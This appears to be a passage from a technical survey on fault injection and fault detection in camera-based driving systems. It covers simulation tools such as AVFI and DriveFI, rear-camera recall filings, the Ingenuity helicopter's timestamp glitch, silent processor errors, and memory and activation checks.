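Several tools can inject faults at many points of a driving system, from the camera to the brakes. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes one that works with the CARLA simulator. It can alter camera images, corrupt control commands, add errors to a network's weights, and delay, drop or reorder messages. It reports driving outcomes rather than average precision: the share of trips completed, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation, which is how long a safety mechanism would have to react.

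In the first AVFI tests, traffic violations increased significantly when commands from a camera-only agent reached the car late. The longest delay was 30 frames, or 2 seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

Possenti and colleagues briefly describe two later tools, CarFASE and FADE. CarFASE is open-source and also uses CARLA. Its developers demonstrated it on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, by changing the brightness of the images and adding random black and white dots. FADE covers cameras and lidar, and its camera faults build on the list by Ceccarelli and Secci. It separates damage inside a sensor from outside causes, and it can inject several faults at once when a single environmental condition would cause them all. It searches for failures by fuzzing, or automatically generating large numbers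 of varied tests.

A fault-injection tool also needs a rule for when to start a fault. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), an earlier study of OpenPilot, injected faults, such as cutting off the vision data, when the driving situation met a preset condition. This approach requires someone to know in advance which situations are dangerous.

### How DriveFI searches for dangerous moments

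DriveFI, which comes from much the same team as AVFI, calculates the dangerous moments instead. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested it on two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, both of which used two cameras and a lidar. They define the safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop. The same rule applies sideways, with the edge of the lane as the object. The car is safe as long as δ is positive.

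The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h, needs 12.1 metres to stop. If it is about to brake 14 metres from a broken-down van, it has a margin of 1.9 metres. If a fault makes it accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.13 seconds before it brakes, the van is then 12.1 metres away, but the car needs 12.8 metres and can no longer stop in time. If the van had been 40 metres away, the same fault would have left a margin of 25 metres.

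DriveFI looks for such moments in four steps:

1. It runs each driving scenario once without faults and records the system's variables at every step.
2. For each step and each type of fault, it estimates how the car would be moving one step later if the fault had set one variable to a wrong value. It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probable value of each variable depends on the others.
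3. It calculates the new stopping distance and safety margin.
4. It runs a full simulation only for faults that turn a positive margin into zero or less.

The team trained the Bayesian network on simulated drives with and without random faults. They used 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, and applied the search to Apollo in three scenarios of 2,400 steps each. One scenario alone has 98,400 combinations of fault and step. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. (The paper also gives 272 days, which does not match its own calculation.)

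The search took less than 4 hours and found 561 critical faults. In full simulation, 460 of them (82%) proved hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an object in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. All the critical faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 steps, typically when a pedestrian first entered the system's list of objects, when the car began to brake, or when it took a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. The search found no critical faults in the scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane.

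Jha and colleagues put the speed-up at 3,690 times, but this leaves out the 54 hours they needed to simulate the 561 faults. With those hours included, the speed-up falls to about 250 times for one scenario, or about 760 times if the 4 hours cover all three scenarios.

By comparison, 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks caused no hazards. In 2,400 of them, the fault flipped bits in the results of GPU instructions while NVIDIA's system was running. Of these faults, 1.9% silently changed a command to the car and 7.35% crashed or froze the software. The silent errors caused no hazards because the system soon calculated a new command from fresh data, smoothed its outputs and combined several sensors. The car also usually had enough room on the road for a small mistake.

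Random testing is somewhat more effective than this suggests. If the search found nearly all the hazards, about one in 640 combinations on DriveFI's list is hazardous, and testing combinations picked at random from that list would find one about every four days. The 82% therefore shows how well the search works, and a typical fault is far less likely to be hazardous.

The search never selected a wrong label from the camera's own object classifier. It most often selected the throttle (24%), the input to the controller that smooths the commands (18%) and the obstacle's class after the system had combined its sensor data (15%). Apollo also had a lidar, so a wrong camera label in a single frame evidently mattered little. A search limited to single faults does not cover a camera that stays broken.

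In another respect, the search may overstate the danger of single faults. The simulation updated 7.5 times per second, so one wrong value lasted 0.13 seconds. Production systems update 60 to 100 times per second, according to Jha and colleagues, so they would replace a wrong value about ten times as fast.

In separate tests, faults lasted 10 to 100 steps. In one run, the throttle was wrong for 30 steps, about 4 seconds, and the car compensated by braking afterwards. In another, a throttle fault of the same length began when the car had too little room left to stop.

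More recent work applies the same idea to bit flips. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) searches for the most damaging bits and the most dangerous moments in OpenPilot. It ranks the network's weights and bits using recorded drives, selects the most damaging flip in each round by a chosen measure, and then tests the flips in 60-second drives in CARLA. Because the flips are chosen for the damage they do, the results describe a worst case rather than the random flips that neutrons cause. TIARA, a method by Hegde and colleagues, saves computing time by splitting the work into two stages. It first injects faults into the network, then estimates their effects on the vehicle in a commercial driving simulator.

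### Injecting the perception error itself

A dead camera, a crashed GPU and a flipped bit in a network weight can all make a pedestrian disappear from the list of detected objects. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* alters the list directly, without simulating the cause. The test program takes each vehicle's true position from the simulator, adds ordinary sensor error, and then removes, moves or delays vehicles or inserts nonexistent ones. Some earlier models of perception errors could alter objects that were in the scene but could not add new ones.

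The test covers a single situation, in which a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with the right of way approach from its left at up to 54 km/h. A simplified controller looks for a gap and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The team ran this 8,695 times without injected errors, and about one run in a hundred ended in a collision. They ran it another 9,661 times with injected errors. The table shows how much each error multiplied the odds of a collision, which are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without.

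| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
| --- | --- |
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| All vehicles in a blind region missing | 4.9 times |
| All positions rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| One vehicle invented | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

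A delay of 0.29 seconds produced no significant change, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A vehicle at 54 km/h moves 4.4 metres in the shorter time and 8.7 metres in the longer.

Other results depend heavily on the layout of this one junction. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect at any angle. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.1, but doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter. At a junction with traffic from the right, the dangerous direction might well be left.

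The multipliers also understate the effect of an error that is definitely present. In the runs with "permanent" errors, the program decided at the start of each run whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, 18% of these runs contained an error, yet the odds of a collision were 3.9 times as high across all of them, including those without one. A rough calculation suggests that 15 to 20% of the runs with an error ended in a collision.

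One of the paper's main findings does not fit this design. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres with injected errors, and in the permanent runs it fell by 1.73 metres. If the 82% of permanent runs without an error were like the baseline, the average distance in the other 18% would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible because the baseline average was only 8.6 metres. Something other than the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision counts do not show this problem, since at probabilities of 1% and 5% they did not differ significantly from the baseline.

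Because the method doesn't model the causes of errors, its results apply to any sensor or detector, but they don't show which fault produces which error. An engineer worried about a cracked lens would first have to test a real detector to find out how many vehicles the crack makes it miss, and for how long.

### Realism, the choice of agent and fault frequency

How well a simulated collision predicts a real one depends on how closely the simulation matches a real camera and car. In the CARLA test, the agent received small computer-generated images, and the faults were again added to the finished images instead of the raw data. DriveFI's stopping-distance formula leaves out skidding and slopes, so a margin that is safe by the formula may be too short on a wet hill.

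The driving agent matters at least as much, so a fault that is harmless in one car may be dangerous in another with the same camera. *Kayotee* (2019) criticises earlier studies for testing sensor faults on agents that were simpler and had fewer sensors than those in production. The two industrial systems also differed. With a fault in Apollo's lane classification, 43% of runs took the car closer to an obstacle or further from the lane centre than any fault-free run had. DriveAV coped much better with such faults, which Jha and colleagues attribute partly to an additional network that detects free road surface. This is not a clean comparison, because the two systems drove different scenarios in different simulators.

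Like the failure lists, these experiments do not show how often faults occur. A black image may look far more dangerous than a blurred one in a simulator but cause fewer crashes on the road if it is much rarer.

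## Records from systems in use: recalls, a Mars flight and computer fleets

Recall filings and repair records describe faults that arose in use rather than being injected in experiments. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report gives the number of vehicles involved, an estimate of the share that have the defect, and usually the cause.

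Many of the reports from 2025 and 2026 concern rear cameras, because a federal standard, FMVSS 111, requires the view behind the car to appear when the driver shifts into reverse. A blank screen violates the standard even if nobody gets hurt. These images are mostly for human drivers, so the recalls show how cameras, connectors and computers break, but not how a neural network responds to such faults.

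### A short circuit at power-up

In November 2024, Tesla noticed that it was replacing more car computers than before. It investigated the battery supply, the age of the hardware and the software versions, and decided on a recall on 27 December. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) gives this sequence:

1. The driver wakes the car, and its computer powers up.
2. With certain combinations of software and hardware, a current flows backwards on the computer's circuit board. Cold weather can increase it.
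3. The reverse current can short the board's primary power component, its secondary one, or both.
4. The rear camera's image is lost, and the screen stays blank in reverse.

(Tesla entered "NR", for not reported, in the form's box for the cause and put the explanation in the chronology.)

Around 18 December, Tesla began sending cars a software update that changes the power-up sequence. The update prevents the short but cannot repair a board that already has one, so those cars need a new computer. The earlier power-up sequence, which was set by software, had caused permanent hardware damage. Testing the computer only in a warm workshop might never have revealed the fault.

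The recall covers 239,382 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that 2% of them, or about 4,800, had the defect. By the end of December it knew of 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, but no collisions.

In its first filing, Tesla promised to replace computers that had shorted and those that had suffered "stress" that might lead to a short. Two days later, NHTSA sent a letter, *Rearview Camera Image May Fail/FMVSS 111* (2025), asking how Tesla would identify these computers. Tesla's March letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), still mentioned stress, but in its amended filing in April, Tesla promised a new computer only if the car had set an alert indicating a short. A computer that the reverse current had weakened without triggering an alert could therefore stay in the car.

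### Did the other cameras stop too?

Tesla's filings and Transport Canada's notice mention only the loss of the rear camera image. According to Electrek's *Tesla issues recall on over 200,000 vehicles for the self-driving computer failure*, the entire computer fails, disabling the active safety features, automatic wipers and high beams, cameras, GPS and navigation. Electrek argues that Tesla mentions only the rear camera because that is the failure that violates the federal standard.

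Tesla's workshop instructions give this account some support. *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025) lists four alerts, any one of which requires the technician to replace the computer. Two of the alert names refer to electronic fuses for "autopilot1" and "autopilot2", and the other two refer to a power problem in a 12-volt converter labelled "cam". The alerts therefore appear to concern the power supply of the driver-assistance computer and of cameras in general, rather than the rear camera specifically.

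The alert names, however, don't show how many cameras lost power, or whether a car with one shorted component could still use the others. The official documents establish the loss of the rear image, and the rest depends on Electrek's reporting. If the whole computer did stop, the car's vision network would have produced no output.

### Solder, contacts and seals

Hyundai traced its rear-camera failures to how a supplier packed and fitted a cable. From March to June 2025, its engineers tested 21 camera assemblies from cars whose cameras had reportedly stopped working, and found cracked solder near the wiring harness terminals in some. According to Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V808* (2025), the supplier had no standard procedure for packing the harnesses, so the cables' position and movement could vary during assembly. Some cables were twisted, and the tension damaged individual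 wires. If the shield line was damaged, the terminals could lose contact. The replacement harness has a shorter felt covering, which makes it more flexible.

In certain Dodge and Ram vehicles, heat cracked the solder of the camera's microprocessor. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V552* (2026), from FCA US, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge and Ram vehicles, attributes the cracks to "thermal fatigue". A chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and every cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them. FCA US also recalled 47,379 replacement camera modules. *Rearview camera image may not display* (2025), a summary of that recall, places the cracks in the microprocessor itself, but the later filing places them in the solder. The difference matters to engineers because a cracked joint, unlike a cracked chip, may work again when it cools or when the car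 shakes.

Ford's largest recall of this kind involves a fault much like the worn camera plug in the first section. Magna made the cameras, and one of its suppliers changed the tooling for a circuit-board connector without permission. The new connectors pressed less firmly on their contacts. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V572* (2025), the weak contact led to fretting corrosion, in which tiny movements rub through a metal surface and the exposed metal oxidises. The image can then be blank, distorted or inverted, intermittently or permanently.

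GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V212* (2026) describes a moisture problem in the Chevrolet Malibu's camera. A flaw in the bonding process could weaken the glue that holds the camera housing together, and the camera's position on this car could expose it to water. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall* covers a manufacturing problem with the central vision processing module in certain Chrysler, Ram and Jeep vehicles. Debris from machining may have stayed in the vehicle and could stop the rear image from appearing.

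| Recall | Vehicles | Estimated share with the defect | What breaks | What the driver sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, January 2025 | 239,382 | 2% | Power components on the car computer | Blank screen |
| FCA US, August 2025 | 219,577 | 100% | Solder under the camera's microprocessor | Blank, black, blue or inverted image |
| Ford, September 2025 | 1,456,417 | 2.7% | Contacts on the camera's circuit board | Blank, distorted or inverted image |
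| Hyundai, 2025 | 143,472 | 1% | Camera harness and its solder | Faulty image or none |
| GM's *Recall Quarterly Report 26V212* (2026) | 276,879 | Not given in the quarterly report | Camera housing seal | Distorted or blank image |

An inverted image is hard for a computer to detect. Every pixel is intact, the frame arrives on time and the picture is sharp, so a check for black frames, noise or missing packets would pass it. Ceccarelli and Secci's catalogue of camera failures has no separate entry for this fault, but it is evidently not rare. Ford alone recalled another 889,950 vehicles in March 2026 because the rear image might flip or invert, according to *Incorrectly displayed rearview camera image/fmvss 111* (2026). A driver who sees the road at the top of the screen knows at once that something is wrong, but may not notice that left and right have been swapped. A detector given the swapped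 image would report a plausible car on the wrong side.

### What the percentages mean

The defect shares in the table aren't comparable. Ford's 2.7% equals its rate of warranty claims (27 per 1,000 vehicles), so it appears to count cameras that owners had already brought in for repair and would leave out contacts that were corroding but still worked. Tesla's 2% is more than five times its rate of warranty claims at the time (0.37%), so it must include failures that Tesla had not yet seen or that it expected later.

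The 100% for the Dodge and Ram vehicles presumably means that every vehicle had the suspect part. It cannot mean that every camera had failed. NHTSA's *Back up camera failure* (2025), which closed the regulator's inquiry into the Dodge Journey, counts 5,259 warranty claims for 226,250 cars, or at most 2.3% of them. Those cars overlap only partly with the recalled vehicles.

Ford's count of claims may include cars outside the recall. The first claim dates from 6 May 2014, before Ford built the earliest of the recalled vehicles on 25 June. The count is global, and at 27 claims per 1,000 vehicles it would cover about 1.63 million vehicles.

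NHTSA's inquiry into the Journey gives better evidence about a cause than any of these shares, because the older cars serve as a control group, which most recall filings lack. The regulator found that cars built in 2019 and 2020 had nearly twice the rate of camera repairs of those built in 2017 and 2018. The increase followed the introduction of a new camera part.

None of these figures gives the failure rate of car cameras in general. Recalls cover only faulty batches, so dividing the failures by the number of recalled cameras leaves out all the cameras that nobody had reason to recall.

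### Software that loses the picture

Many of the largest recalls involve no broken hardware. According to *Recall 25V315000*, a software error could delay, freeze or drop the rear image in 1,076,138 Ford vehicles. *Rearview camera image may not display/fmvss 111* (2025) describes a Toyota recall of 1,024,407 vehicles whose rear image could freeze or go blank. Frozen and late frames, which researchers create deliberately in experiments on camera links, also occur in ordinary cars. In another Ford recall, covering 849,310 vehicles, an interface module may overheat and shut down, but the remedy described in *Rearview camera image may not display* (2026) is a software change.

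Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) describes an error that kept camera streams from reaching the computer behind the display for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time. Tesla found the delay on an engineering vehicle on 10 April 2026 and began sending out a corrected version the next day. It recalled 218,868 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of only 27 warranty claims that might be related, so the size of a recall is a poor guide to how much trouble the fault caused.

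One software recall did affect machine vision itself. Ford's image processing module can become overloaded and reset when it has to track too many moving objects around the car. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026) states that this interrupts the rear image and various driver-assistance features, and that the dashboard may show warnings such as "Pre-Collision Assist Not Available". If the resets recur often enough over several drives, the functions can stay off. The first filing covered 339,619 vehicles. TFLcar's *Nearly 255,000 Ford and Lincoln SUVs Recalled* (2026) gives a revised figure of 254,640.

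Ford's engineers eventually triggered a reset in road tests, but not reliably, because it needed a very particular environment. Warranty data showed that the fault was concentrated in certain cities and among chauffeured cars. Ford had found 0.9 claims per 1,000 2025 model-year Lincoln Aviators and concluded in April 2025 that the risk was not unreasonable. It reopened the case in March 2026 after further talks with NHTSA. Ford knew of no accidents.

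In experiments that inject faults at random times, a fault is as likely on an empty road as in a crowd. The Ford case shows why this is a weakness, because the module fails when there are many pedestrians and vehicles to track, which is when the driver most needs it. Tesla's short circuit, by contrast, occurs as the car powers up, normally while it is parked.

The records also cover forward cameras, which send their images to software instead of a screen, but in less detail. *Forward Sensing Camera Malfunction* reports that a camera fault in certain 2024 and 2025 Mazda cars may disable automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. Ford (2025) issued a service bulletin for Escape and Corsair cars that show "Front Camera Fault" and have stored codes for lost communication between modules. In these cases the car detected the fault and switched functions off, so the records don't show what a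 network does with a damaged image.

### One lost image on Mars

The best-documented case of a camera-guided machine losing a frame is the sixth flight of Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter on Mars, on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes the flight.

Ingenuity estimated its motion from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Adding these measurements up over time gives position, speed and attitude (the direction in which the craft is tilted), but small errors add up as well. A camera pointing straight down therefore took 30 pictures a second to correct the estimate. For each picture, the software

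1. read the timestamp to find out when the camera had taken it,
2. predicted where features on the ground, such as rocks and ripples in the sand, should appear at that moment,
3. found where they actually appeared, and
4. used the difference to correct position, speed and attitude.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one picture and gave all later pictures the wrong timestamps. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth and adjust its speed, and kept doing so for the rest of the flight, with tilts of more than 20 degrees and spikes in power consumption.

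The wrong timestamps did more harm than the missing picture because they spoiled every later correction, 1,800 for each further minute of flight. The inertial sensors could easily cover the gap left by the missing picture, since the next one was due a thirtieth of a second later.

NASA does not give the size of the timing error, but an error of one frame illustrates the mechanism. At 4 metres per second, the helicopter moves 13 centimetres in one frame, or a thirtieth of a second. In steady flight this offset is constant and does little harm. But if the helicopter tilts at 30 degrees per second, the camera turns by one degree in that time, and from a height of 10 metres the ground directly below appears to shift by 17 centimetres. The software treats this shift as an error in its position estimate and changes the estimate to match. The controller, which adjusts the rotors 500 times a second,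 responds to the false correction by tilting the craft the other way, which produces a false shift in the opposite direction.

Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip gives two main reasons. The engineers had designed the controller to stay stable despite considerable errors, including errors in timing. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, so that its motion estimate would stay smooth. Once it was no longer using the sharp but mistimed images and relied on inertial data alone, the oscillation stopped, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at the planned speed.

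The navigation software compared features on the ground with a prediction, and NASA does not describe it as a learned network, so the flight is not evidence of how a detector would perform under the same fault. But the fault was in the timestamps rather than the images themselves, and any system that combines images with motion data relies on such timestamps. It is unclear whether the original glitch was in hardware or software.

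### Pixels that go bad with age

Image sensors wear out more quietly. New hot pixels, which read too high even in the dark, appear throughout a sensor's life and do not heal. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects based on pixel size, sensor area, and ISO*, counted them in single-lens reflex cameras, compact cameras and phones. The number of new defects per year grew in proportion to the sensor's area. For CMOS sensors, the type that most cameras now use, the rate per square millimetre was proportional to

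S^(−3.07) × ISO^0.5,

where S is the width of a pixel and ISO is the camera's sensitivity setting.

By this formula, halving the pixel width gives 8.4 times as many new defects per square millimetre. A sensor with the same number of pixels then has a quarter of the area, so it develops about twice as many defects in total. Raising the sensitivity fourfold, as a camera does at night, also doubles the number, because amplification makes weak defects visible.

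The study used consumer cameras, which are switched off most of the time. A car camera runs for hours behind a hot windscreen, and the leakage that makes a pixel hot rises steeply with temperature, so the formula may not hold for car cameras. The KITTI detectors tolerated hundreds of black dots, but hot pixels are bright and stand out most in night scenes, which that experiment did not cover.

### Processors that miscalculate

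Operators of large data centres run the same tests on huge numbers of processors, so they can find chips that calculate wrongly without crashing. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one at Facebook. A program calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 while working out the size of a file before decompressing it. The correct answer, rounded down, is 156, but one core of the processor returned 0, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly.

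| Fleet | Published result |
| --- | --- |
| Google, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) | A few faulty cores per several thousand machines |
| Facebook, Dixit and colleagues (2021) | Hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Alibaba, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) | 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, among more than a million |

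In all three results, roughly one processor in a thousand or a few thousand was faulty. Alibaba's figure is the most precise. Its engineers found most of the faulty processors before the machines went into service and about a tenth in regular tests afterwards, so one round of testing at the factory is not enough.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on 54 days of training a language model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Six of the 419 unexpected interruptions were due to silent data corruption, a rate of one per 3.5 million GPU-hours that excludes any corruption nobody noticed.

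These rates may not apply to cars, because their chips go through different tests, run at different temperatures and often have extra protection. If the Alibaba rate did apply, a million cars with one processor each would include about 360 whose processor sometimes miscalculates. Repeating a calculation on the same core may not reveal such a defect. Google's engineers found a core that encrypted data wrongly and then decrypted it with the matching error, so the fault appeared only when another machine tried to read the data.

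### Blank screens get reported

How often a fault appears in the records depends on who can see it. Drivers notice a blank screen immediately, but even then they seldom report it to the regulator. Ford knew of 44,123 warranty claims and 195 complaints to NHTSA, or one complaint for every 226 claims, although the claims are global and the complaints are mostly American. The Dodge Journey had 5,259 claims and 73 complaints, or one complaint for every 72 claims. Estimating failures from complaints alone would give a figure too low by a factor of about a hundred, and the factor would differ for each car.

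Complaints also come in bursts. NHTSA's *Loss of rear-view camera image* (2025) lists the reference numbers of 109 complaints behind an inquiry, and 43 of them fall within a range of only 166 numbers. If NHTSA numbers complaints in order of arrival, something such as a news report or a recall letter probably prompted those owners to write at about the same time, since their cameras are unlikely to have all failed at once.

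Regulators also influence the number of recalls. According to *Ford Issues Its 11th Backup Camera Recall in 2025* (2025), 11 of Ford's 85 recalls in that year up to then concerned rear cameras, after NHTSA had imposed a $165 million penalty over earlier ones. A company penalized in this way has good reason to recall cars it might otherwise have left alone. Many recalled cars remain unrepaired, and S&P Global AftermarketInsight's *Carfax says backup camera recalls surge* (2026) puts the number of American vehicles with an unrepaired rear-camera recall at nearly 7 million.

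Carmakers differ in what they count as a warning in their recall filings. Tesla and FCA US list the blank screen itself as the warning to the driver, while Ford and Hyundai, whose cameras can also lose the image, write "None".

Silent errors can go unreported because nobody notices them. Nobody looks at the picture from a forward camera, so a slight blur or a swapped colour can last for years without a warranty claim. If a flipped bit makes the detector miss a pedestrian for one frame, the driver will probably not notice, and by the time anyone investigates, the software has overwritten the bit. The miss then looks like one of the network's ordinary mistakes. An investigator could identify the hardware error by running the recorded image through the same network on a fault-free computer and comparing the results, but only if the car had stored both the image and its network's output.

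## Tests of detection and recovery methods

A safeguard can mask a fault, preventing it from affecting the output, or diagnose it, reporting that something is broken and ideally what. The difference matters most for faults that grow. A camera that corrects its bad photosites delivers clean pictures for years, but if it doesn't count them, nobody knows when it is nearing the limit of what it can correct.

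### Checks on the frame

Dead-pixel correction works on the raw data, before demosaicing spreads the error. The camera either looks up bad photosites in a list from the factory or compares each photosite with its nearest neighbours of the same colour. If a red photosite reads 255 and the red ones around it read between 52 and 58, the camera replaces the 255 with their median, about 55. The comparison fails when the neighbours share the defect. A blemish 50 pixels wide darkens them all alike, so none stands out.

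To check a link, the sender calculates a checksum from the data and the receiver repeats the calculation. The simplest checksum is a sum. Readings of 50, 60 and 70 add up to 180, so if the 60 arrives as 61, the receiver gets 181 and detects the error. If the 70 also arrives as 69, the two errors cancel and the check misses them. Camera links therefore use cyclic redundancy checks, which also depend on the order of the bits. A 16-bit check detects any error that flips only one bit, and misses about one in 65,000 randomly scrambled packets. No checksum detects an old frame that is sent again, because its data is intact.

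A frame counter catches most old frames. The sequence 101, 102, 102 reveals a repeat, and 101, 103 a loss. However, it matters where the camera adds the number. If the image sensor hangs and the ISP goes on numbering copies of the last picture, the receiver gets frames 103, 104 and 105 with correct checksums and identical, outdated content. Comparing the pictures themselves would expose this, since sensor noise makes even two raw pictures of a parked car differ slightly. (Completely black or overexposed frames are an exception.)

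Software can also reject any frame older than a set limit, such as 100 milliseconds. This catches delays on a congested link, but only if the timestamps are right. On the Mars helicopter, the pictures after the lost one were intact and current but had the wrong timestamps. An error of one frame, or 33 milliseconds, would pass a 100-millisecond limit. Comparing the pictures with motion-sensor readings can catch such an error, because the camera and the gyroscope should both show a turn beginning at the same moment.

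A watchdog timer catches crashes and hangs by restarting the computer or raising an alarm unless the software resets it in time. It would have missed the fault in the irradiated board that output "bird" 39 times, because the board kept its normal pace and would have reset the timer every time. Running a stored test image with a known result can catch some of these wrong outputs. One test per second takes about 3% of the computing time at 30 frames per second, and it reveals a wrong weight if that weight affects the result for the test image. It almost always misses a bit flip that lasts a single frame.

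### Checks on memory and arithmetic

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. In a small version, the Hamming code, four data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 make the number of 1s even in each of these groups:

```
check 1: positions 1, 3, 5, 7
check 2: positions 2, 3, 6, 7
check 4: positions 4, 5, 6, 7
```

If bit 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, and their numbers add up to 5, the position to repair. If bits 3 and 5 both flip, check 1 covers both, so it still passes. Checks 2 and 4 fail, so the circuit flips bit 6, which was correct, leaving three wrong bits in the word. An extra check bit over the whole word prevents this by distinguishing one flip from two. Memory that uses this scheme commonly protects 64 data bits with 8 check bits, an overhead of 12.5%. It repairs one flip per word and reports two, but three can lead to a wrong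 repair.

Error-correcting memory preserves whatever value it receives. If an adder doesn't finish in time at low voltage and computes 127 + 1 as 112, the memory stores 112 with check bits that match it, so error correction doesn't detect the mistake.

Repeating a calculation and comparing the results can detect arithmetic errors. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* lists the classical forms of this method. With two copies, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it has to calculate again. With three, it can take a majority vote. These methods need roughly two or three times the computation, and they miss any fault that the copies share. For example, if two processors receive the same frozen image, their results will match even though the scene has changed.

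The survey also covers algorithm-based checks, which use a property of matrix multiplication:

```
[1 2]   [5 6]   [19 22]
[3 4] × [7 8] = [43 50]
```

The columns of the left matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by the right matrix gives 62 and 72, which match the column sums of the result, as they should. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. For a left matrix with 1,000 rows, the check adds one row, which means 0.1% more multiplications, plus the additions needed for the sums. Floating-point rounding requires a small tolerance, so the check misses very small errors. It also misses a flipped bit in the left matrix's weights if the software calculates the column sums after the flip. Storing the sums of the correct weights in advance lets the check catch this error.

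### Range limits compared with duplication

Li and colleagues consider the overhead of duplication too high for real-time systems and tested a range check instead. Most harmful bit flips make an activation enormous, so the researchers recorded the normal range of values in each layer, widened it by 10% and treated anything outside it as an error. If a layer's activations normally run from 0 to 40, the limit is 44.

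They injected faults into three older image classifiers that use floating-point numbers, and the check caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer, which would reduce undetected harmful faults about 13-fold. They also report a precision of 90.2%, but their printed formula divides the number of harmless faults detected by the number of faults injected, so a higher value would be worse. The figure makes sense if it is one minus that ratio, which would mean that about a tenth of the injected faults caused a needless alarm.

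Their later method, Ranger, limits the values instead of raising an alarm. It reduces an activation of 10³⁸ to a value within the normal range, and the rest of the network can usually tolerate the remaining error. The hardware alternatives in the table protect latches, small circuits that hold values between the steps of a calculation.

| Method | Reported improvement | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
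| Range check with alarm | Catches 92.5% of harmful faults | No figure; the checks can run in parallel |
| Ranger, on eight networks | 3 to 50 times more resilient | Negligible, with no loss of accuracy |
| Latches that suppress particle strikes | 6.3 times fewer errors | 1.15 times the latch area |
| Latches with redundant nodes | 37 times fewer | 2 times the latch area |
| Triplicated latches | 1,000,000 times fewer | 3.5 times the latch area |
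| All three kinds of latch, chosen bit by bit | 100 times fewer | About 20% more latch area |

As the last row shows, a designer can triplicate the latches that hold the high exponent bits, where flips cause most of the wrong answers, and leave most of the others almost unprotected. The software and hardware rows are not strictly comparable, because the range-check figure is based on wrong answers from the network, while the latch figures are based on errors in the latches.

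Range limits miss wrong values of ordinary size. If a bit flip turns an activation of 3 into 12, the result is still well below the limit of 44. This problem should be worse in networks that use 8-bit integers, where no flip can produce an enormous value, but these tests covered only floating-point formats.

Ranger also masks faults without diagnosing them. If a bit in a weight is stuck, Ranger may limit the same activations in every frame for months while nobody repairs the memory. Counting how often it intervenes would add almost no overhead and would let it diagnose faults as well as mask them.

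### Telling a bad image from a bad calculation

The monitor that Geissler and colleagues built in 2023 raises an alarm and also reports what kind of fault it has found. It builds on the contrast between memory faults, which change a few activations hugely, and image faults, which change many slightly. For each monitored layer, the software

1. adds up all the values in each channel,
2. sorts these sums and keeps up to eleven markers (the smallest, the largest and every tenth percentile between them),
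3. compares each marker with its range on fault-free training images, and
4. passes the comparisons to a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions learned from examples.

Above the lower limit of the normal range, a marker q gets the score

½ · (1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)),

where q_max is the highest value seen without faults. At exactly that value, the score is 0.5. A marker 20% above it scores 0.60, and a marker of 10³⁰ scores 1. A score of 1 for the largest sum alone suggests a memory fault, while several scores around 0.6 suggest a noisy or blurred image. An engineer can read the tree's questions and see why it raised an alarm.

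Each experiment used 100 images, with 100 random fault injections per image. Only about 1 to 3% of the memory faults silently corrupted the output, so 10,000 runs gave just 100 to 300 useful examples. The team therefore added 500 rounds of bit flips in only the three highest exponent bits. They then removed markers until detection began to get worse, and found that two to four markers were enough.

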